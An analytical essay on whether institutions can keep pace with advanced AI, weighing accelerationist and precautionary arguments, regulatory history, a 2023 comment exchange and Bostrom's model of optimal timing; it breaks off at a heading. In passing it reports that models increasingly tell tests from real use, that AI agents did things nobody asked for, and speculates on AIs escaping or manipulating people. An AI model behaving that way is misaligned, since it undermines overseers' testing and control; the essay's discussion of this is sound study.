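# Can institutions keep up with advanced AI? The case for rapid development and the case for precaution

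## What the dispute is about

The dispute over how governments should treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is mostly about speed. Accelerationists want companies to develop advanced AI as fast as possible, or at least faster than now. Safety-oriented writers give priority to preventing catastrophic harm from AI, and many want development to slow until safeguards catch up. The split doesn't follow ordinary politics very closely, since someone can want AI development to slow and still think housing or drug rules are far too strict. The systems at issue are frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them.

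Both camps often argue from recent history. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes one side pointing to the 1990s, when American policy shielded the internet from regulation and a new economy grew up on it. The other side points to social media, which legislators left largely alone for two decades, and connects that neglect with a mental health crisis and damage to democracy. Such analogies help only if we know which feature of the earlier case produced the result, so it makes sense to analyze the two arguments first.

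### The argument for speed

The case for building quickly runs roughly like this:

1. Governments and other large bodies have lost the ability to build, decide or reform at reasonable speed. (This is the claim of institutional stagnation.)
2. Rules tighten easily, above all after accidents, and governments seldom loosen them. (This is the regulatory ratchet.)
3. Delay has a large human cost, because people die or stay poor in the years before a beneficial technology arrives.
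4. People can still build AI, because governments find it hard to impede.
5. Therefore developers should build advanced AI quickly, and governments should regulate it lightly.

Few writers defend the whole chain in this order, but several defend large parts of it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes legislatures and agencies as slow, badly informed about technologies that are still changing, and prone to capture, which happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to constrain it. Dickinson argues that officials are cautious because of how blame falls. A drug regulator faces public anger for approving a harmful medicine but very little for holding back a good one, since nobody can identify the patients who would have lived. Officials therefore lean towards delay, even where delay does more harm than the drug would have.

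Dickinson uses "ossification" to describe procedures piling up until agencies can no longer update their rules. This isn't quite a ratchet, because an ossified rule stays where it is, whereas a ratchet turns in one direction. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst and long-standing advocate of light technology regulation, makes a similar point in *Governing Emerging Technology* (2022), where he gives the "near-permanence of regulation" as a reason to look for alternatives to legislation. He too is describing rules that last, not rules that grow. The stronger claim that regulation only grows needs its own evidence, which people usually look for in the history of American nuclear power.

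The premise that AI is hard to impede creates a problem for the argument that governments should hold back. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), Thierer quotes the scholar Konstantinos Stylianou, who thinks it "almost impossible for traditional legislation to catch up" with technological progress. If that were literally true, no rule could cause any delay, so strict and light rules would produce the same result and there would be no point in asking governments to hold back. The argument needs a weaker premise, that AI developers currently need few permissions and that governments could take this freedom away. Thierer himself holds the weaker view that technology drives social change but also responds to social pressure.

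### The argument for precaution

In the same form, the safety-oriented case is:

1. Some harms from advanced AI may be irreversible.
2. Safeguards take time to develop.
3. Developers do not bear the full cost of failure, so they have too little reason to wait for safeguards on their own.
4. Therefore capability should wait for safeguards.

Much of the evidence for these premises appears in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which surveys research published before December 2025. Nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report. Both camps can use its findings partly because it makes no policy recommendations.

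Their most solid example of irreversibility is the publication of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned). Once a developer publishes them, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily than they could on a company's own servers. The example that worries safety-oriented writers most is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in the relevant areas. The first premise therefore depends heavily on the word "may", and a critic can reasonably ask how likely such an outcome is.

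The claim about safeguards is less speculative. In mature safety-critical industries, a system often has to meet a numerical reliability threshold before anyone may use it. Bengio and colleagues found that computer scientists could not yet give such assurances for AI. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so testing before release could miss a dangerous capability.

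To show who is harmed, they give the example of a model that lets someone fabricate intimate images of a real person. The victim suffers the psychological and social harm, and the developer mostly doesn't. Competition makes this worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that skips the tests.

But waiting helps only if the extra time produces safeguards and rivals wait too, and the list above includes neither condition. According to an essay on the law and policy site Just Security, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, no major jurisdiction had banned research into general AI, partly for fear that a ban would push the research elsewhere. A slowdown could leave everyone worse off if it gave a less careful developer the lead. Competition makes developers careless, and it also makes it harder for any one of them to stop.

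### The problem of timing

An older literature about when to regulate a new technology underlies both arguments. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), the Arizona State University law professor Gary Marchant defines the *pacing problem* as a situation in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". He had already written in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) that this gap leaves some problems under increasingly obsolete rules and others under no meaningful rules.

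For example, Tekla Emborg points out in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act covered AI systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT then reached 100 million users in two months, and in the last weeks of 2023 negotiators were still arguing over how to treat models like it.

Some gaps are less serious. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) mentions that maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, and that many states make it a crime to leave a car unattended. Both rules cause trouble for self-steering machines, but a legislature could fix either with a short amendment. The pacing problem becomes serious when lawmakers have missed a whole category, or when the category keeps changing while they write.

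The *Collingridge dilemma*, from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), explains why acting earlier is not an easy solution. As *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes it, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen"; by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. Social media fits this pattern if its critics are right. Rules would have been easy to impose when the platforms were small, but few people could then have said which rules to write. By the time the harms were publicly debated, the platforms had billions of users and a large advertising business depended on them.

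Bengio and colleagues describe much the same problem for AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society unprotected.

People often cite Collingridge in support of early control, but according to Just Security, his own remedy relied less on predicting harms than on keeping decisions about technology flexible or reversible, so that they could be corrected later without much difficulty. This reasoning applies as much to rules as to the technology itself.

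### Who has to prove what

Two policies respond to this uncertainty in opposite ways. Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, defines the *precautionary principle* as the belief that governments should curtail or disallow innovations until developers can prove that their innovations will cause no harm. The book gives the example of the Food and Drug Administration's 2013 order to 23andMe to stop marketing health information with its $99 home genetic test. The company later returned to the market with a more limited set of results.

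Under the opposite default, *permissionless innovation*, anyone may try a new technology or business model unless someone makes a compelling case that it will cause serious harm, and society deals with problems if they appear. Uber and Lyft took this approach when they offered rides to the public first and argued with city taxi commissions afterwards. Advocates take the early commercial internet as their model.

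Thierer opposes the precautionary principle, and his definition sets a standard no developer could meet, since no one can prove the absence of all harm. Rosner and Bakir, who are sympathetic to the principle, describe it in *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* as considering possible future harms and acting before there is full certainty. Their version lets a government act on incomplete evidence but leaves open how much the developer must prove. Thierer concedes in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything?* (Technology Liberation Front, 2017) that the principle has many versions and is not always as rigid as its critics suggest. The version that matters most for AI is precautionary regulation, which requires evidence of safety before anyone may build or use a technology.

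The two policies also differ less in extreme cases than their names suggest. Thierer accepts precaution where a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and cites restrictions on owning uranium as an uncontroversial example. He thinks precaution generally makes no sense for harms that are improbable, intangible, distant, reversible or trivial. The AI disaster that safety-oriented writers fear would be tangible, irreversible and catastrophic, but there is no agreement on how probable it is or when it might happen. Thierer offers no rule for such mixed cases beyond weighing costs and benefits case by case.

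Much of the dispute falls in that gap. An accelerationist can say that a speculative danger doesn't meet the standard. A safety-oriented writer can answer that even a modest probability justifies precaution if the loss is large enough and permanent, and that by the time the danger is clearly immediate, it may be too late to act.

### The premise that both sides share

Advocates of rapid development openly cite slow institutions. The case for precaution depends on that slowness just as much, since it would lose most of its urgency if governments could write and enforce a good rule within weeks of seeing a problem. Both sides can cite the *International AI Safety Report*, which states that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. For instance, some rules apply only to models trained with more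 than a set amount of computing power, but developers have since learned to improve a model's results by using more computing power when it answers, which such a threshold doesn't count.

Dickinson concludes from this kind of slowness that legislators should mostly stay out. Dickinson expects that they will write rules for last year's technology, that powerful companies will help write them, and that agencies will fail to revise them. On this view, general law on fraud, negligence and contract can handle most new harms as they reach the courts. Safety-oriented writers conclude that if the law can't move faster, the technology will have to move more slowly. Emborg's essay for Verfassungsblog presents the same choice between faster oversight and slower technology. Most of the essay is about faster oversight, but Emborg thinks it a mistake to dismiss slowing the technology, and asks what an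 emergency brake on highly capable AI would look like.

Some people try to avoid the choice. Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, prefers soft law (guidelines, standards and codes of conduct that no court directly enforces) as the least bad option for AI. Thierer reaches a similar view and calls it "second-best". Soft law can change quickly, but it relies on companies keeping promises that may reduce their sales, and Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on whether voluntary safety measures work in the long run. LawAI, a research institute, proposes "radical optionality", in which governments would avoid overregulating now while quickly building the institutions, information channels and legal powers to act later. This assumes that governments can build those things quickly, which believers in institutional stagnation deny.

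The slowness of institutions doesn't by itself favour rapid development or precaution. The choice between them depends on which mistakes people can correct afterwards. Accelerationists fear a bad rule that is never repealed, while safety-oriented writers fear a bad outcome that nobody can reverse. Regulating early does fairly little harm if bad rules do get repealed, and a late law is tolerable if the technology's harms can be repaired.

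### Four questions for the cases

Nuclear power, medicines, genetic engineering and the internet have been regulated long enough to test some of the claims in this dispute. AI rules and proposals to slow AI development are much newer, but the same questions apply to them.

1. **How long did a binding rule take?** The clock starts when the problem became visible and stops when someone could enforce the rule. A law that passed quickly but took effect years later was slow.
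2. **Did the rule later tighten or loosen, and why?** The ratchet predicts tightening after accidents and almost no movement back. The reason matters because officials who relax a rule after years of good safety data are doing something different from officials who relax it because an industry complained or a deadline became embarrassing.
3. **What did delay or haste cost?** An honest count includes the people who went without a useful technology as well as those whom a harmful one injured. The first group is much harder to count, and estimates of its size depend heavily on what one assumes would have happened otherwise.
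4. **Could a mistake be undone?** This covers rules as well as technologies. A regulator can withdraw a medicine from sale, though not the injuries it has already caused. A developer can't retrieve model weights that thousands of people have copied. A legislature can repeal a bad law, but whether legislatures actually do so is something to check case by case.

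## A 2023 exchange: are institutions past repair?

In May 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI and thinks the technology could kill everyone, published "AI #11: In Search of a Moat". A reader asked in the comments how the trend towards ever more regulation could reverse with only human intelligence and weak AI. The reader thought it couldn't, and that this was a good reason to build powerful AI quickly. The exchange is informal and some of its claims are odd, but the reader states several steps that published versions of the argument tend to leave implicit, and Mowshowitz answers with examples that later events have tested.

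### The argument in the comments

The commenter's case goes roughly like this:

1. People never relax the regulatory ratchet. The argument for a rule sounds more convincing than the argument for dropping it, and the people who defend rules tend to have higher status, as well as jobs that depend on the rules.
2. Housing, the federal budget and serious research on aging are therefore beyond reform.
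3. AI research can still proceed, because developers are racing one another and researchers under one government can reproduce what another government has blocked.
4. Without powerful AI, everyone now alive will die. Medical research as humans practise it won't produce a treatment for aging within the lifetime of a child born today.
5. Powerful AI may well be controllable.
6. If it isn't, people who would have died anyway lose nothing.

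The claim about control depends on several guesses. The commenter thinks that extra intelligence brings sharply diminishing returns on real problems, and that apparent sudden jumps in AI ability are illusions. In the commenter's view, developers could build narrow, "myopic" systems that pursue only the immediate task. Such a system would fail if it tried to escape or manipulate someone, because it would have too little relevant training and too little information about its target. The commenter also thinks computing power is so scarce that, even if superintelligent AI already existed, building enough hardware for it to challenge humanity would take several decades.

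The commenter ends by comparing two futures. In one, AIs that learned from human writing replace humans. In the other, humans keep control, but competition turns them into immortal cyborgs with fewer and fewer organic parts. The commenter sees little difference between the two, and none for somebody who is already dead.

Mowshowitz called this defeatism. He pointed out that the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement for more homebuilding was winning some battles, that research on aging existed and would improve, and that the United States had balanced its budget as recently as the 1990s. He agreed that AI has upsides but didn't think they justified the risk. He also strongly disagreed with the claims about diminishing returns and controllable systems, and said that even if those claims were right, everyone would still end up dead, only "slightly slower". He accepted that it would be a crux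 of their disagreement if the commenter really didn't care whether humans existed after the commenter's own death, and said that in that case he would take the gamble too.

The argument also treats delay as permanent. Most safety-oriented writers want AI to wait for safeguards, so the lives lost under their policy would be those of people who die during the wait, not of everyone alive. Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate that loss. And if the shortage of computing power keeps AI from threatening humanity, it might also keep AI from curing aging quickly.

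The commenter's hospital example raises a bigger problem. The commenter had dropped out of medical school in disgust and imagined using a set of superintelligences to start a hospital whose medicine actually worked. But somebody has to license that hospital and approve its drugs. If people never relax rules, new cures will get stuck in the same system as the old ones. The commenter therefore needs AI that can get around institutions as well as invent things, and an AI that can get around any regulator seems hard to control.

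### Why rules pile up

The economist Mancur Olson offered a respectable theory that supports the commenter's pessimism. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that people contribute to a group effort only if their own share of the gain is worth more than what they contribute. Suppose a rule earns ten firms $1 million each per year and costs ten million customers $2 each, for a net loss to society of $10 million a year. The rule survives because any one of the firms would spend a few hundred thousand dollars defending it, even if the other nine contributed nothing, while no customer would give up an afternoon to save $2.

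Olson extended this to whole countries in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). Interest groups form slowly and rarely disband, so a stable society accumulates them and becomes slower to make decisions and adopt new technology. He thought this helped explain why West Germany and Japan, where dictatorship and defeat had broken up the old groups, grew faster than Britain after 1945.

An accelerationist can read this as saying that only an upheaval can weaken entrenched interest groups, and that AI is a better upheaval than a war. Olson was less fatalistic, and thought that freer trade and larger markets also weaken them. His theory can also predict too little regulation as well as too much. On that reasoning we should expect too few rules on AI safety, because a danger spread thinly over millions of people is as hard to organise against as a $2 overcharge, and the small group with a lot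 at stake includes the companies that build AI.

The raw counts support the commenter's claim that rules accumulate. The Code of Federal Regulations, which collects the standing rules of US federal agencies, had about 23,000 pages in 1960, 102,000 in 1980 and 188,000 in 2021. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group at George Mason University, counts words such as "shall" and "must" in the code, and its total rose from about 400,000 in 1970 to over a million. The growth has been uneven, with nearly 50,000 pages added in the 1970s and only about 11,000 in the 1990s.

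Page counts are a crude measure, because an exemption also takes up pages. The effect on the economy is disputed too. A study by Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto used word counts to estimate that accumulating federal rules had slowed American growth by 0.8 percentage points a year since 1980. But Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok (2018), using the same kind of word counts, found that regulation mostly didn't explain the decline in new American businesses. The decline was no greater in heavily regulated industries than in lightly regulated ones. Tabarrok is a libertarian economist who has criticised drug regulation for decades, so one would not expect him to favour this result.

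Governments can also reverse the accumulation if they set out to. In 2001 British Columbia began counting its regulatory requirements and told ministries to cut them by a third within three years. They cut slightly more than that, and the province then kept the total from rising again.

It is also unclear whether agencies have become slower at making rules. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2012) examined rules from the US Department of the Interior between 1950 and 1990 and found little sign of ossification. The department kept issuing many rules, mostly quite fast, even as Congress and the courts added procedures. The law professor Richard Pierce replied that most of those rules were minor, and that the problem is with expensive and contested ones. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gave this view some support in 2012 when it found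 that the agency responsible for workplace safety had taken over seven years on average to finish a significant standard, and 19 years in the slowest case.

These findings are compatible because an agency can issue hundreds of routine rules on time and still take a decade over a controversial one. Binding rules for frontier AI would almost certainly be controversial.

### The agency that Congress abolished

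The Civil Aeronautics Board is the clearest counterexample to "never". From 1938 the board and its immediate predecessor decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what price. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the scheduled airline business and approved none. Most of the big airlines liked this arrangement, as Olson would predict.

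Economists had criticised the system since the 1950s. Their best evidence came from California and Texas, where airlines that flew only within the state were outside the board's control and charged roughly half as much for similar distances. Senator Edward Kennedy publicised the comparison in hearings in 1975. Two years later President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to chair the board. Kahn loosened its rules and urged Congress to take away its powers. Congress did so in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

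This contradicts the commenter's explanation as well as the prediction. A high-status official argued for abolishing his own agency and won against a well-organised industry. In 2006 the GAO reported that median fares had fallen by almost 40 per cent since 1980, after inflation, although fares had also been falling before 1978, as jets replaced propeller aircraft.

But the board regulated prices and competition. A separate body, the Federal Aviation Administration, wrote the safety rules, and Congress left those in place. The regulatory ratchet is most plausible for safety rules that follow accidents. We can learn little about those from airline deregulation, so American nuclear power is a better test.

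### Housing since 2023

The commenter's first example of something impossible was housing, which Mowshowitz also used as his first example of progress. Mowshowitz had a decent case even then, because Montana and Washington passed laws that spring requiring many cities to allow duplexes or larger buildings where they had allowed only single houses. In 2025 Texas opened commercial land in its larger cities to apartments.

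California is a harder test because its rules were among the strictest. The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), passed in 1970, requires public agencies to study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. Opponents of new housing can sue over the adequacy of the study, and the delay alone can stop a project. On June 30, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, AB 130 and SB 131, that removed many of these obstacles. The governor's office called them "the most consequential housing and infrastructure reform in recent state history" in *Governor Newsom signs into law groundbreaking reforms to build more housing* (2025).

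AB 130 exempts many urban housing projects from CEQA. The law firm Best Best & Krieger explains in *California Legislature Enacts Significant Revisions To CEQA* that the site can't exceed 20 acres and must be in a city or urban area, on land with existing development on or around it. Holland & Knight, another law firm, adds in *California Legislature Enacts Major CEQA Reforms for Housing-Rich Infill Projects* that agencies get 30 days to approve or reject a qualifying project, and that SB 131 limits the review of projects that narrowly miss the exemption.

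According to the law firm Allen Matkins, Newsom refused to approve the state budget without the bills, which sped up what would otherwise have been a long and controversial process. So reform was possible after 55 years, but it took a governor willing to hold up the budget. The exemption also did not change local zoning, as Pillsbury points out, so a city can still limit a site to small buildings. A separate law signed that October overrides local zoning near major public transport stops.

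Some changes since then have gone in the other direction. The 2025 package also exempted advanced manufacturing, but in August 2026 the legislature passed a bill to narrow that exemption (CalMatters, *A year after their promise, lawmakers again reform environmental planning*, 2026). Reformers have also started to disagree with each other. *Why are pro-housing groups split on Proposition 45?* (Christopher, 2026) describes a ballot measure meant to make building easier, which some pro-housing groups opposed because they expected it to produce sprawl.

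Changing the law also doesn't guarantee that homes get built. California has ordered its cities and counties to plan for 2.5 million new homes by 2030, but Christopher (2026), in *Almost nowhere in California is building enough, according to the state*, found only five jurisdictions on track. Meeting the target would take over 300,000 homes a year, and the state has been permitting roughly 100,000. High interest rates and construction costs explain part of the shortfall, and a law from mid-2025 has had little time to work. Still, someone who wanted an affordable home in 2023 could reasonably feel that the commenter had a point.

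### Permits, the budget and aging

The federal counterpart of CEQA is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which dates from the same year. It makes agencies study a project's environmental effects before deciding on it, but doesn't forbid any project. Opponents can sue if the study leaves something out, and agencies have responded by writing longer studies. The White House office that oversees the law found that full impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, and that a quarter took over six.

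In June 2023, a few weeks after the exchange, Congress set a two-year deadline for these statements and limited most of them to 150 pages. The Supreme Court went further in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal rail regulator had written an impact statement of over 3,600 pages, but a lower court rejected it, partly because it didn't fully examine the extra drilling and refining that the railway might cause elsewhere. All eight justices who took part sided with the railway. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, said that courts had greatly expanded what began as a modest law. He told courts to defer substantially to agencies on what a study should cover, and said that agencies needn't assess the effects of separate projects.

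This looks much like a ratchet running backwards. Judges had tightened much of the process by demanding more from each study, and they later relaxed those demands. The effect on projects is less certain, because an agency that misses its deadline may need more staff, and many projects also need state permits.

Mowshowitz's budget example is weaker. The federal government ran surpluses from 1998 to 2001, after tax increases, limits on spending and a stock market boom that raised tax receipts. It has run a deficit every year since. The surpluses show that balancing the budget wasn't "impossible", but the later deficits show that a reform can be reversed within a few years of succeeding.

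Both sides can cite evidence on aging. A large trial to test whether metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, delays age-related disease has struggled to find funding since researchers proposed it in 2015, partly because no company can make much money from an old drug. But in late 2023 American regulators accepted early evidence for a drug meant to lengthen the lives of large dogs, the first such decision for any species. These cases are little evidence of whether humans could treat aging by 2100. The commenter was forecasting most of a century of medicine and offered only personal experience of hospitals as evidence.

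### Disliking stagnation and still fearing AI

Mowshowitz agrees with much of the commenter's criticism of institutions but rejects the proposed solution. He is critical of much regulation outside AI. In *Housing Roundup 7* he writes that Americans don't trust their government to be competent and "are right not to do so". In *Housing Roundup #14* he complains that fire rules for buildings cost far more than the risk justifies, and suggests letting buyers and tenants sign a waiver instead.

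Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board until late 2023, gives a more developed version of this position in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025). She borrows a distinction from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies* between dynamism, "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition", and stasis, which values stability and control. Toner thinks critics are wrong to call safety advocates anti-technology or afraid of risk, but that some of the advocates' policies do favour stasis. Her examples include the preference for only a few leading AI projects, attempts to keep dangerous models out of most people's hands, and the brief push in 2023 to require licences for training frontier models. She helped run workshops on licensing that summer and concluded that it wasn't feasible, at least at the time.

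But Toner also counts AI itself as a threat to dynamism. A world in which AI systems make the decisions and humans are dead or powerless wouldn't be dynamic in her sense, even if its economy were busy. A world that avoided this by concentrating power among very few people wouldn't be dynamic either. She therefore prefers measures that add information and leave decisions dispersed, such as transparency requirements, whistleblower protection and independent audits. She admits she doesn't have a full solution. Audits might not be enough if one found something terrible and nobody had the authority to act on it.

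David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk, replied that Toner had picked an important dimension but that another distinction was needed. Building more housing, transport and energy changes society in fairly predictable ways, and he thinks governments suppress it far too often. AI and biotechnology, however, can change the rules everyone else operates under. He considers it a category error to treat both as "progress" and then be for or against it.

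This matters because people apply the housing argument to AI. Frazier's *From Paralysis to Progress* argues that well-meaning procedures can accumulate until they stop progress, and applies this to state AI laws. California's experience suggests that the argument is right about housing. In Manheim's view, it doesn't automatically apply to AI, because a badly designed apartment block does limited damage and the city can require a better one next time.

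Manheim adds that dynamism depends on stability. Postrel wants people to have commitments they can understand and enforce over time, and to be free to build their own systems of rules within a larger framework. Such systems take time to develop, and if technology changes the situation every few months, they become obsolete before people can learn which ones work. So someone who values decentralised adaptation has a reason to want AI to develop more slowly.

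Manheim then argues, less convincingly, that society should make an active choice about whether to build smarter-than-human AI, but that it doesn't need better planning or better regulatory choke points. He puts his hope in norms and culture. It's hard to see how a society could make such a choice, or enforce it against a company that disagreed, without an institution.

### Reform that arrives too late

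Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in the second part of *AI and Leviathan* (2023) that technology is changing faster than institutions can adapt. He describes liberal democracy as occupying a "narrow corridor" (a phrase from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson) between a state too strong for society to restrain and one too weak to protect anybody. AI could push a country out of this corridor in either direction. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) develops the same idea, arguing that mass surveillance could lead to despotism and that powerful private actors could make the state largely irrelevant.

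The third part of *AI and Leviathan* describes a scenario in which the American government barely adapts. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and agencies can't keep track of the activity they are supposed to regulate. New drugs pile up at the Food and Drug Administration until patients turn to grey markets, which is roughly the hospital problem in the commenter's argument. Congress eventually passes a flurry of reforms on issues that had been deadlocked for years, but they "still aren't radical enough". By the 2040s, a group of engineers is ready to switch on a superintelligence, and no remaining institution can stop them.

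It's a scenario, and some of its details are guesswork. But it shows how Mowshowitz could be right that reform happens and still have too little reform to make AI safe. The reforms discussed above were not quick:

| Rules | In force from | Main loosening | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline routes and fares | 1938 | 1978 | 40 |
| Federal environmental review | 1970 | 2023 and 2025 | 53–55 |
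| California environmental review of urban housing | 1970 | 2025 | 55 |

These figures exaggerate the delay somewhat, since nobody needed to reform the rules on the day they took effect. The last stage can also be fast. Congress deregulated the airlines three years after Kennedy's hearings, and Newsom got his exemptions through in a single budget season. Collecting evidence and building a coalition took most of the time, and that work could start early for AI.

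Still, three years is a long time in AI. In *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, Parekh (2026) drew on *New York Times* reporting to describe governments in September 2026 as mostly debating, drafting and waiting. By then OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which their AI agents had done things nobody asked for, and OpenAI had paused training twice since July. The commenter's confidence in 2023 that attempts to misbehave would fail trivially now looks much less justified, though these episodes don't show that AI is uncontrollable.

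The examples are also one-sided because each involves a government removing or relaxing a rule. Safety-oriented writers mostly need governments to create competent new oversight of a technology that few officials understand, which is harder. In *Ninety-five theses on AI*, Hammond says that Congress will need a legislative productivity "not seen since FDR", and that the bureaucracy will need "firmware-level" changes to hiring, purchasing and administrative procedure. He also warns that adding layers of process to the government's own use of AI raises the risk that government fails altogether, so he wants less regulation of that use in order to have a state that can regulate.

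### Making reform the main task

If institutions can change but usually change slowly, an obvious response is to work on the institutions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) propose this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and are founding a research organisation, STABL, to pursue it. They sort views on AI by whether someone takes seriously AI's power to transform society and whether that person takes seriously the human and organisational bottlenecks that slow its effects.

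People who answer yes only to the question about AI's power expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI executives in this group, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who focus on slowing AI down because they also think outcomes depend only on how capable it is. The commenter belongs in this group too. People who answer yes only to the question about bottlenecks treat existing professions and procedures as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues think institutions provide stability in a turbulent period but need serious reform to keep doing so.

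They use medicine as their example. An optimist says that AI will soon cure most diseases, and a sceptic answers that clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients. The sceptic is right about the bottleneck, but the discussion usually stops there. The useful question is how to make trials faster without making them less safe. For instance, computer simulation might replace some testing, and regulators might reorganise their procedures. Faster trials would also address the commenter's complaint about aging more directly than building superintelligence would, since any treatment will have to go through trials, whoever or whatever discovers it.

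Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* notes that there are detailed plans for building more capable AI and for aligning it with human values, but little discussion of how to prepare society for it.

The proposal depends on having enough time. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve. If that's right, the bottlenecks that delay the benefits also delay many of the harms, and reformers might get the years they needed with airlines and housing. But some harms can bypass these bottlenecks. A hospital can't use a new drug until regulators approve it, but a criminal can use AI to break into the hospital's computers without anyone's approval. Kapoor and colleagues want societies to become more resilient to such harms, and call resilience the most neglected defence.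 Building it would again fall largely to the institutions they want to reform.

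## Nick Bostrom's calculation of the cost of delay

If advanced AI is delayed until safeguards are ready, some people will die in the meantime who might otherwise have lived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate how long a delay would be justified despite those deaths. His result startled some of his admirers, because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* had done a lot to spread the idea that AI could wipe out humanity.

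In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is dangerous, but so is doing without it. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age, and he expects that superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths. Some critics of AI compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will certainly die without the operation. The patient still has to decide when to have the surgery, since a better surgeon might become available.

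### Launch now or never

His simplest model has two options. Either developers launch superintelligence today, with probability x that it kills everyone at once, or nobody ever launches it. Launching raises the average remaining lifespan of people now alive if

(1 − x) × (years of life with superintelligence) > (years of life without it)

Bostrom puts the right-hand side at 40 years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). For the left-hand side, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy people of that age in rich countries die at a rate of roughly 0.07 per cent a year, and someone whose risk of death stayed at that level would live about 1,400 more years on average.

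So launching gives the average person more expected years of life if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. At a 50 per cent risk, they can expect 700 years. At 97 per cent they can expect 42, slightly more than 40, and at 98 per cent only 28.

The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the highest acceptable risk under this calculation would be 33 per cent.

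Bostrom denies that this makes a 97 per cent risk acceptable. He told a critic that the model shows only that, under its stated assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at risks up to that level. It doesn't account for who gets the extra years, and it values a person's thousandth year as much as their next one.

Bostrom says in a footnote that x can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The formula therefore gives the same answer for a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and for a plan that certainly kills 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. The critic pointed out that nearly everyone would find the second option horrible, and that the first is arguably worse, since it would probably leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom replied that going out and killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting a technology proceed,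 even if the numbers match. That seems right to me, as it would to anyone who thinks killing is worse than failing to prevent a death, but the formula doesn't include that distinction.

### Waiting for safety

Real developers can also wait, so the second model accounts for delay. In this model, each year they wait, 2.5 per cent of people die and safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion.

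Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth annually. The first year of waiting takes five percentage points off the risk and costs 2.5 per cent of the population, so it's worth it. After nine years the risk is about 19 per cent. Another year would then remove less than two points, and the deaths during that year would roughly cancel the gain. In general, the best waiting time is

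t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p is the initial risk, r is the rate at which the risk declines, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. (If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately.) For this example the answer is 9.4 years. With an initial risk of 20 per cent it is eight months, and with 5 per cent there is no reason to wait at all.

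Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If progress is very fast, the safety work is soon finished. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, waiting reduces it too little to justify the deaths that occur during the delay. Long waits are best at intermediate rates of progress, mostly when the initial risk is very high.

Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5 per cent is questionable, though, because it is over three times the actual rate. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Bostrom's figure gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over people's lives, when most people alive today are fairly young and won't die for decades. The model therefore overstates how many people would die during a short delay. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and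 halves every year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of 2.6 years. With a realistic death rate, it gives a little over four.

### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

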